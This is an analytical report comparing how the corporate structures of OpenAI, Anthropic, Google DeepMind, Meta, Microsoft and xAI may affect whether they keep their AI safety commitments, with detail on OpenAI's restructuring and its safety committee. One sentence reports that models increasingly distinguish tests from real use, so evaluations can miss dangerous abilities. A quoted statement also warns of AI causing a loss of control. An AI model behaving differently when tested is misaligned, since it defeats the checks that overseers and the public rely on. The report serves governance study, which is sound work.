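# Corporate structure as an explanation for differing AI safety commitment records

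## The companies, their promises and who controls them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all build large general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023 they have publicly promised to build them safely by testing models before release, guarding them against theft, publishing the test results and, in the worst case, holding a model back. Several of the companies signed the same documents, but their records of keeping these promises differ, and so do the people and bodies that control them. A charity appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. A trust without a financial stake elects most of Anthropic's board. Google DeepMind and the AI labs of Meta and Microsoft sit inside large listed companies, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

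Whether a company's form of control affects how well it keeps its safety commitments is an open question. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, is sceptical. She argues that all three companies start from the view that AI matters too much to leave to purely corporate incentives, but that they settle conflicts "in favor of financial interest" because AI costs so much to train and run that they cannot do without investors. Even if companies with unusual structures did keep more of their promises, the structure might not be the reason. People who worry about dangerous AI may found a company, give it an unusual structure and also run it cautiously, so their beliefs would explain both the structure and the record. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder,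 and it is hard to rule one out with only six companies to compare.

### What the companies promised

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about testing, safeguards, disclosure, staffing or stopping, whether or not a law backs it. Several companies first made such commitments together in July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the seven promised to have internal and external testers check new models for dangers before release, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it), and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The wording left the companies considerable discretion, since the testing promise applied only to models more powerful overall than the best of that summer, and the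 text named no inspector or penalty.

In May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted, sixteen companies signed a more demanding text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with firms from Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Meta and xAI also signed. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the risks it would treat as intolerable. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks.

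A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards its models need at each level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are examples. The company identifies a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If the model has the ability, or if the tests cannot rule it out, the company must add safeguards before release, such as filters on dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights.

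The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated a framework that year. The report also warns that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a company could keep every testing promise it made and still miss a dangerous ability.

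The companies published their frameworks at very different times relative to the Seoul deadline. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, four days before the summit. Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, just before the deadline. xAI released a draft that month and said it would finish within three months, but did not publish the final version until August. The order lends some support to the idea that structure matters, since the two companies with special bodies to protect their missions published first. But Google DeepMind has no such body and was nine months early. A framework's publication date is also a poor guide to how strict it is or whether the company followed it.

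### Broken, rewritten and missing promises

A company adheres to a commitment if it does what the commitment says while it is in force, and breaches the commitment if it does not. Critics often accuse a company of breaking its word when it has instead rewritten the commitment and followed the new text, withdrawn it, or never made it.

Breaches are hard to establish. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to government testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This looks like a breach, but it may have been slowness, since the companies had entered a political understanding rather than a contract with deadlines.

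A company may rewrite a safety commitment as an honest correction, because the science of testing models is young, or to avoid a breach. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next level of security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that level to. Neither edit broke a promise, so a count of breaches would leave out both.

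A tally of breaches also leaves out commitments that a company never made, so it favors companies that promise less. xAI announced its formation nine days before the White House commitments and never signed them, so it cannot have broken them.

### Boards, votes and duties

A corporation acts through its board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the biggest decisions. Shareholders normally elect the board. Most shares carry one vote, but a company can issue shares with ten votes, or with none, so the people who own most of a company may not control it. OpenAI is an extreme case. When it restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the business and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Yet the Foundation appoints every director. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's prospectus,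 that Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock in a class of shares with no general vote.

Directors have a fiduciary duty to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and for those whose interests it serves. The corporation's legal form determines whose interests those are. In an ordinary corporation in Delaware, the state where most large American companies incorporate, directors must seek to maximise long-term value for stockholders. They may look after employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end, as Law360 explained in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). Directors can still spend on safety, which may well be good business, but they need a business reason for it.

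A nonprofit has no shareholders and cannot pay out its profits. Its directors owe their duty to its purpose. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the nonprofit itself, its mission and its public beneficiaries. Nonprofit control means that a charity appoints and can remove the directors of a for-profit company.

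A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with ordinary stockholders. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires its board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Nothing in that rule gives safety priority when it costs money. Delaware's business court issued its first decision on the duty only in 2026, holding that PBC directors cannot aim simply at the best value for stockholders. The judge then applied a statutory safe harbour that protects directors whose balancing was informed and disinterested, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). PBC directors may therefore put safety ahead of profit, but they have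 considerable freedom to decide against it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a purpose trust, which means its trustees hold property to advance a stated aim rather than for particular people, as in most trusts. The property is a special class of Anthropic stock that pays nothing and exists to elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* provides for five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, under terms meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

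A subsidiary is a separate company that another company owns. It has its own board and charter, and the parent could write a mission into the charter. A division is a department within a company. Microsoft AI and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions, without directors, shareholders or a charter, so the only board that can answer for their promises is the parent's. Google DeepMind is harder to classify. It grew out of a British company that Google bought in 2014 and merged with its own research group in 2023, and it now operates as a unit of Google, which is a subsidiary of Alphabet.

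### Who controls each company

The table shows the situation in December 2026. A body counts as mission-protecting if its job is to put the mission before profit and it has power over directors or releases.

| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Listed? | Mission-protecting body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC under nonprofit control | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | No | The OpenAI Foundation, including its Safety and Security Committee |
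| Anthropic | PBC | The Trust elects four of seven; the general shareholder vote, in which the founders hold 50.1%, elects three | Yes, since November 2026 | The Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet (ordinary corporation) | Alphabet's shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of votes | Alphabet is | None |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation; the lab is a division | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of votes | Yes | None |
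| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation; the lab is a division | Shareholders, one vote per share, none with control | Yes | None |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX (ordinary corporation) | SpaceX's shareholders; Elon Musk holds a majority of votes | SpaceX is, since June 2026 | None |

The two mission-protecting bodies hold different powers. Under the memorandum with California, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, can halt the release of a model. Anthropic's Trust can act only by choosing directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of directors but has no vote on other matters that go to stockholders generally.

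Founders can outvote all other shareholders at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, so the remaining companies in the table are not all under pressure from ordinary investors. Microsoft is the only one of the six where dispersed shareholders choose the whole board. If Meta weakens a promise, the cause may be its legal form or Mark Zuckerberg himself, and knowing the legal form is not enough to tell which.

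The companies' structures have also changed over time, so any attempt to connect a promise with a structure has to use the structure in place when the promise was made. xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, the same month in which, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, it dropped its status as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. SpaceX and Anthropic both went public in 2026, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI expects to follow in 2027 or sooner, its finance chief told staff in August, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

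### Promises with law behind them

Some of these promises are no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each company still decides most of what its framework says and may rewrite it, but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

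The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice offers developers one way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act's requirements apply whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act lets the European Commission fine developers from August 2026.

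OpenAI has a further set of obligations that its competitors lack. In October 2025 it accepted conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware (the restructuring agreements), and a San Francisco court can hear disputes over the California agreement. Legal obligations like these complicate the comparison, because a company that keeps a promise in 2026 may do so because its directors insisted or because its lawyers warned of a penalty. The years from 2023 to 2025 offer a cleaner test of the effect of structure, since little besides the companies' own will and structure made them keep their promises then.

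## Why legal form might make a company keep its promises, and why it might not

When no law requires a company to keep a safety commitment, the company keeps it because the people in charge want to or because somebody can force them. Legal form could affect both, since it determines whose interests directors must serve, who appoints them and who can take them to court. Most legal scholars who have studied OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that these rules can withstand the companies' need for money, computing power and staff. Their reasons differ, and some apply more to making AI safe in general than to keeping a promise.

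### The case that form matters

Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model it cannot make safe, and its newest model fails a safety test. Releasing the model anyway would earn billions. Directors of an ordinary corporation could justify holding it back by citing the risk of lawsuits, but that business reason becomes harder to defend as the profit at stake grows. Directors of a PBC or a charity do not need a business reason, so they can keep the promise openly, even at stockholders' expense.

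A legal form that lets directors keep a promise has little effect if they would rather break it. Directors elected by investors have reason to please them, while trustees or charity directors without shares gain nothing personally from an early release. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, calls such outsiders "Alignment Stewards". He is sceptical of the whole approach but accepts that they have fewer incentives to act against society's interests than directors who profit from sales.

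An investor who lost money from the delay might sue, but the suit would be hard to win. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter includes a safe harbour that protects a decision by informed and disinterested directors unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. A failure to balance competing interests also does not normally count as disloyalty or bad faith, so the company's charter can spare the directors from paying damages.

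An unusual structure is also a public promise that is hard to take back. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace its nonprofit's full control of the business with a large shareholding. AI researchers and former insiders objected, and in April 2025 an open letter, whose signers included three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. In May OpenAI revised the plan so that the nonprofit kept control. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) attribute the difficulty to OpenAI's origins as a charity supervised by two states.

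A company can rewrite its safety framework on its own, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, so the framework lacks the protection of a corporate structure that is hard to undo. Such a structure keeps in place the people who might defend a commitment, but the commitment itself remains easy to change.

### Who can enforce the duties

The public cannot sue a PBC's directors for neglecting the public benefit. Under the Delaware Code, the directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant to help. Only stockholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares can sue over the balancing requirement. In a listed company, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. An ordinary corporation has no minimum holding for suits that stockholders bring on its behalf, as a law textbook on Open Casebook points out, so a PBC is harder to police in this respect.

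Anthropic's stock-market listing made the ownership threshold for suing much easier to meet. In May 2026 private investors valued the company at $965 billion, according to Anthropic. Two percent of that is roughly $19.3 billion, though the law counts shares rather than dollars. Probably few holders apart from investors on the scale of Amazon and Google could have met the requirement alone. In November Anthropic went public at $83 a share, valuing it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Two percent was then worth $30 billion, but the $2 million alternative now applied. That is about 24,100 shares at the offering price, which a campaign group with one rich donor could buy. OpenAI has not listed, so a plaintiff there still needs the full 2%, which Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation both hold many times over.

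Easier access to court may not help safety. The law requires directors to balance profit against other interests, so a stockholder could also sue them for sacrificing too much profit. Courts would defer equally to the directors' judgment in either kind of suit. According to Weiss, nobody had reported a Delaware suit to enforce a PBC's social mission as of early 2026. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit, but it need not publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

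At a charity, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties. Tallarita, a legal scholar who wrote about the problem after Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, described attorneys general as too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. Two attorneys general did extract conditions from OpenAI in the restructuring agreements of October 2025, which partly counters his view. But they were reviewing a huge transaction that had been in the news for months, and a skipped safety test would be much harder for them to notice.

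Anthropic's Trust has a different problem, because it is a purpose trust and has no beneficiaries who could complain. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites Anthropic's legal advisers as saying that the company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Such stockholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but they have little reason to sue trustees for tolerating a dangerous product that is profitable.

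Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, the parents of the in-house labs, have no special mission that anyone could enforce. Their stockholders can sue the directors for harm to the company or its investors, so a broken safety promise matters in court mainly if it costs either of them money.

Tallarita concludes that a company's commitment to a mission is credible only if outsiders have both the power and an incentive to enforce it. He argues that a contract alone cannot provide this, because nobody can write down in advance which chief executive to hire or how to weigh safety against business in every case. He is right about such open-ended choices, but a safety commitment can be much more specific. A promise to publish test results before release leaves little to the board's discretion, and an outsider can see whether the company kept it.

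### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments over time. In their argument, as the Harvard Law Review chapter describes it, a bidder offers to buy a well-behaved company, planning to raise its profits by making it behave worse. Each small shareholder may dislike the harm but accepts the money, knowing that a few shares will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and drop the good behavior themselves. Directors also tend to believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, and they act on that belief even without a bidder.

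The threat of a takeover is a poor explanation for drift from safety commitments at most of the leading AI companies, because Microsoft is the only one whose board a bidder could replace by buying shares from the public.

Directors' beliefs about the law may matter more. One of Weiss's main objections is that the PBC form adds almost nothing, because directors of an ordinary corporation can already defend safety spending as good for the company in the long run. Courts rarely second-guess directors who are informed and free of conflicts. Venture capital funds seldom sue founders, since a reputation for suing would lose them future deals. Founders who want a firmer guarantee can write a veto over risky decisions into an ordinary charter. These points are persuasive about how much freedom directors have. But if Hart and Zingales are right that directors misjudge that freedom, a law that tells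 them to weigh the public interest could change their conduct even where a court would already have let them weigh it.

The chapter itself argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. It uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who own a share of the company's future profits and also provide something it cannot do without. OpenAI's employees fit the description. A sale of their shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, and they could easily find work elsewhere. Microsoft fits it too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that the company's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Neither the employees nor Microsoft needed a board seat to put pressure on OpenAI. The chapter's main example is the board crisis of November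 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman and took him back within days.

Employees can also push a company to keep its promises. Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, has said that they left OpenAI because of concerns about its direction. If a company's researchers care about safety and are hard to replace, it has a commercial reason to keep its promises, whatever its legal form. If these researchers also prefer to work for companies with unusual structures, their influence is another confounder.

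### What an investor can demand

Investors have leverage over AI companies because the companies repeatedly need more money. Venture capitalists typically invest in stages, so a company that needs the next round has to listen to them. Weiss uses an example to show that even a perfectly public-spirited controller will sometimes give in. A company can add a safeguard that raises its product's value to society by 10 points. Its investor threatens to stop all funding unless the company releases the product immediately, and losing the funding would close the company and leave society with zero.

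| Value without safeguard | Value with safeguard | Controller's choice without the threat | Controller's choice under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release; company closes | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with safeguard | No release; company closes | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with safeguard | Release without safeguard | 10 |

The controller drops the safeguard only in the last case, where the product does more good than harm even without it. Believing that its AI will bring enormous benefits therefore gives a company a reason to compromise. Weiss concludes that only a "fundamentalist", who puts minimising risk above all else, could resist the pressure completely, and that such a person would also deprive society of useful products.

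The example treats the investor's threat as credible, although an investor who closes the company loses its own stake. It also leaves out public promises. If the company had publicly committed to the safeguard, dropping it would damage its reputation, and that damage might be enough to change the controller's choice. A public commitment could therefore strengthen a mission-protecting body in its negotiations with investors.

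The sums involved suggest that the pressure is real. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026. According to the company and its later closing announcement, it sold about 1.1 billion of its own shares in the November public offering. At $83 each, that comes to roughly $92 billion before fees. Even so, The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that the company will probably spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns through billions more. A company with that much new cash is harder to threaten than one about to run out, so if Weiss is right, companies should be most likely to break their promises shortly before a funding round.

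OpenAI once tried to weaken the profit motive directly by capping its investors' returns, at 100 times the original investment for the earliest investors. Weiss doubts that such caps work. Large technology companies invest partly to get early access to the technology or to sell computing power, and a cap on returns doesn't reduce either incentive.

He also shows how a cap could backfire. Suppose two people each own half of a company worth $100 million, and one of them has a payout capped at $50 million. A safeguard has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. The uncapped owner expects to gain $2.5 million. The capped owner gains nothing if the value rises and loses $5 million if it falls, for an expected loss of $2.5 million. That owner therefore has a financial reason to oppose a safeguard that is good for both the company and the public.

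### Can the guardians do the job?

A director who is independent of investors may still be a poor judge of AI. Weiss points out that founders know far more about their technology than outside directors, who may miss a danger or block a harmless product because they distrust the founders' motives. This is a serious objection to relying on outsiders for safety in general, but a weaker one to relying on them to make a company keep its promises. Checking that the company ran the tests it promised takes much less expertise than deciding whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

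Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may do too much. They know of only one earlier company, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where self-appointed guardians could override investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with profit. Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced they would end the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, and in 2022 it gave the partner what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The guardians had hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's board crisis.

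Fried and Reiter discuss two cases, which is little evidence, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's had worked quietly for about two decades. Fried also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Their more useful point is that investors will be less willing to fund a company if the body protecting its mission is stronger. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the Trust's power, a provision they call a "kill switch". It limits the damage that overzealous trustees can do, but it also makes the trustees weaker when they are right.

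Several scholars have considered remedies. The Harvard Law Review chapter considers paying employees in shares that depend on safety targets, but someone would have to measure safety, and such shares typically pay out after three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. It also considers bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, but doubts that enough people would buy them. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, regard the special structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as full of conflicts. They want corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. This rule would at least stop investors from favoring start-ups without a committee. But the committees would face the same pressure from funders and suppliers, and the rule would not cover Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft.

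Tallarita said that a watertight design might be possible but "no corporate planner has come up with one" (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). That is a high standard, because a structure that doesn't fully prevent drift could still slow it. If a company with such a structure broke fewer promises than its rivals, that would be evidence that legal form matters.

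### Five predictions

Few companies can get investors to accept an unusual legal structure, which complicates any comparison. Weiss cites a count of 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture investments overall. Anthropic could adopt an unusual structure because investors were so eager to fund it. Its first large funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, when the median for such rounds was $11 million. The same bargaining power may have let it spend more on safety, so a good safety record could be due to investor demand as much as to legal structure.

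The arguments for and against legal form lead to different expectations about what the companies' records should look like:

1. **Protected companies score better.** If form matters, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with mission-protecting bodies, should do better in outside assessments than Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Cautious founders could produce the same gap, so this is weak evidence unless the comparison can separate the two.
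2. **Adherence changes after structure changes.** A company that weakens its mission-protecting body should afterwards keep fewer of its commitments, and one that strengthens it should keep more. Comparing a company with its own past removes some confounders, although new leaders or new competition may arrive at the same time.
3. **The mission-protecting body acts in a crisis.** When a commitment conflicts with a large commercial interest, the OpenAI nonprofit or Anthropic's Trust should use its powers to defend the commitment, and its decision should hold. A body that never acts might be powerless, or might have prevented the conflict out of sight.
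4. **Safety teams survive.** Companies with a mission-protecting body should keep their safety teams and give them the staff and computing power they promised, even when product teams want the same resources.
5. **If market pressure dominates, all forms converge.** The companies' commitments and records should grow more alike whatever their structure, with each company loosening its promises as its rivals do. Convergence on stricter promises would point instead to new laws.

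## What OpenAI's governing documents allow its nonprofit to do

OpenAI's nonprofit can defend a safety commitment only with the powers its governing documents give it. Until October 2025, those powers covered everything the business did. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the business's directors and can stop the release of a model, but on matters other than safety and security, the directors may weigh the mission against investors' financial interests.

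### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary with a "capped-profit" structure to raise money for larger projects. Investors' returns were capped, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

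*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's plans, describes the nonprofit's power in those years as management-level control. The nonprofit had authority over how the business was run, and the mission came before profit in every decision. OpenAI had also given the nonprofit governance of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided never to sell it.

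OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. A new PBC would have run it, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say over AI than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their influence, because they supervise charities and this charity would no longer have controlled a business. OpenAI had not committed to making its old mission the new company's public benefit.

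OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 without conceding any of its critics' legal arguments. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was meeting all its legal obligations and that many of the critics' arguments would fail given a fair account of the facts.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing the restructuring since October 2024, with financial advice from an investment bank. Under Delaware law, she represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, with prompting OpenAI to change its plans. The two then spent months negotiating conditions, 20 by the coalition's count, before letting the deal close on October 28, 2025. The table,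 based on the coalition's comparison, shows what remained in place.

| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | PBC since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints all directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit? | Always | No | On safety and security only |
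| Special role over AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |
| State oversight | Through the nonprofit's control of the business | Almost none over the business | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the restructuring agreements |

### Choosing the directors

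The Foundation controls the business through a special class of shares called Class N. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, while the Foundation holds these shares, it has the sole power to appoint the business's directors and can also remove them. The business also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or, with limited exceptions, to issue more stock with voting rights on directors.

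Other shareholders can remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain, this takes a two-thirds vote, and they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, the Foundation's original 26% could not block such a vote alone, but removing a director over its opposition would take about 90% of the remaining shares. The Foundation would then appoint the replacements. Investors could use this power to punish a director who had cost them money, but they could not easily take over the board.

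A more serious weakness is that mostly the same people run both organisations. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business, including Sam Altman, its chief executive. If the Foundation considered dismissing the business's whole board, those nine would be voting on their own seats. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance. This has some merit, since a separate charity board might know too little about the business to judge it. On safety and security, directors must put the mission first on both boards, so their legal duties do not conflict there.

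Not For Private Gain (2026) found that six of the ten directors serving at the start of September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. The restructuring agreements require a majority of the directors on the business's board to be independent, but that board decides whether a director's outside interests count against independence.

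### The second independent seat

The agreements address the overlap between the two boards partly by requiring directors who sit on both to take a yearly course on their duties to each. The business's compliance chief provides the course together with outside lawyers. The agreements also required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not sit on the business's board. The first was Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

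The second is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He also joined the SSC and attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published on the deal's first anniversary, accepts that his appointment met the minimum but argues that having only two of eleven directors serve solely on the nonprofit's board defeats the purpose. California's text could support a stricter reading, because it calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) to serve only on that board. OpenAI had written that an existing nonprofit director would leave the business's board. Instead it added a newcomer, and the nine others kept both seats. Delaware's version requires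 only that two directors serve solely on the nonprofit's board.

Christiano's arrival probably matters more for the committee than for the balance of votes. When Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 on the committee's new power to delay releases, its members were Kolter, a computer scientist, and fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI would be unlikely to have picked him if it wanted a compliant overseer, but he cannot stop a release alone.

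### What counts as safety and security

On safety and security issues, the business's charter allows its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary PBC duty to balance interests. If an OpenAI model failed a safety test, the directors could not lawfully consider the billions a delay would cost investors when deciding whether to release it.

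The directors could still release the model for other reasons. The rule restricts which reasons they may act on, and outsiders can't easily check those. The mission is also broad enough to support either releasing the model or withholding it. A director might sincerely believe that people will benefit from having the model sooner, or that OpenAI must earn money to stay ahead of less careful rivals. Neither reason depends on stockholders' interests, but both lead to the same decision as putting profit first.

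The rule also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. California's text includes all actions and decisions SSC members take in that role, so the committee may be able to bring a matter under the rule by taking it up. The committee's remit is the safety and security of "model development and deployment", which suggests it covers training and internal testing as well as public releases. It is less clear whether the rule covers lobbying against a safety law, and Not For Private Gain expresses regret that the agreements do not explicitly include it.

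Two unpublished documents might settle such questions. One is a September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. The other is a contract between the Foundation and the business that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general, so his office can check the company's conduct against it, but the public cannot. By September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "effective approval right".

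### Who decides on a release

The SSC can require additional safeguards or halt a model's release, even when the model is below the risk thresholds at which OpenAI's own rules would stop it. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. This is the most direct power over a safety commitment that either company's mission-protecting body has, since Anthropic's Trust would have to replace directors to get the same result.

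But under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, not the SSC, makes the ordinary release decision. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, while the SSC oversees major releases. The committee therefore relies on the people it oversees for information. Its chair is entitled to all the information that the business's directors receive, but this helps only if management has told the directors about a problem.

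The agreement also describes the committee's power over model releases in two ways, as a right to approve them and as a power to halt them. An approval right would mean that no model could be released until the committee said yes, whereas a power to halt means that a model is released unless the committee objects, which is much weaker if its members are busy or poorly informed. The framework does not resolve this ambiguity, because the version in force in September 2026 dated from April 2025 and, according to Not For Private Gain, did not reflect the division into a nonprofit and a PBC or the committee's power to stop a release.

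### A rich charity with few staff

The SSC's few members are part-time directors, and OpenAI makes far more safety decisions than they could follow. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly for its grant programmes, and had no chief executive. At a trial in May, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

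The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point because the business must supply, free of charge, whatever staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides under the agreement. The Foundation is not short of money either. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on its wealth. If the committee does lack staff, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation's directors have not used their right under the documents to insist on them.

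That wealth could also make the Foundation a less impartial guardian. Nearly all of it depends on the value of OpenAI's business, and the Foundation will receive additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed and could influence the SSC's judgment. The trustees of Anthropic's Trust, by contrast, control stock that pays nothing. OpenAI's committee members may not lawfully consider the Foundation's gains in safety decisions, but they know that if the company succeeds, the Foundation will have more money for curing diseases, one of its main programmes.

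### The missing word "safely"

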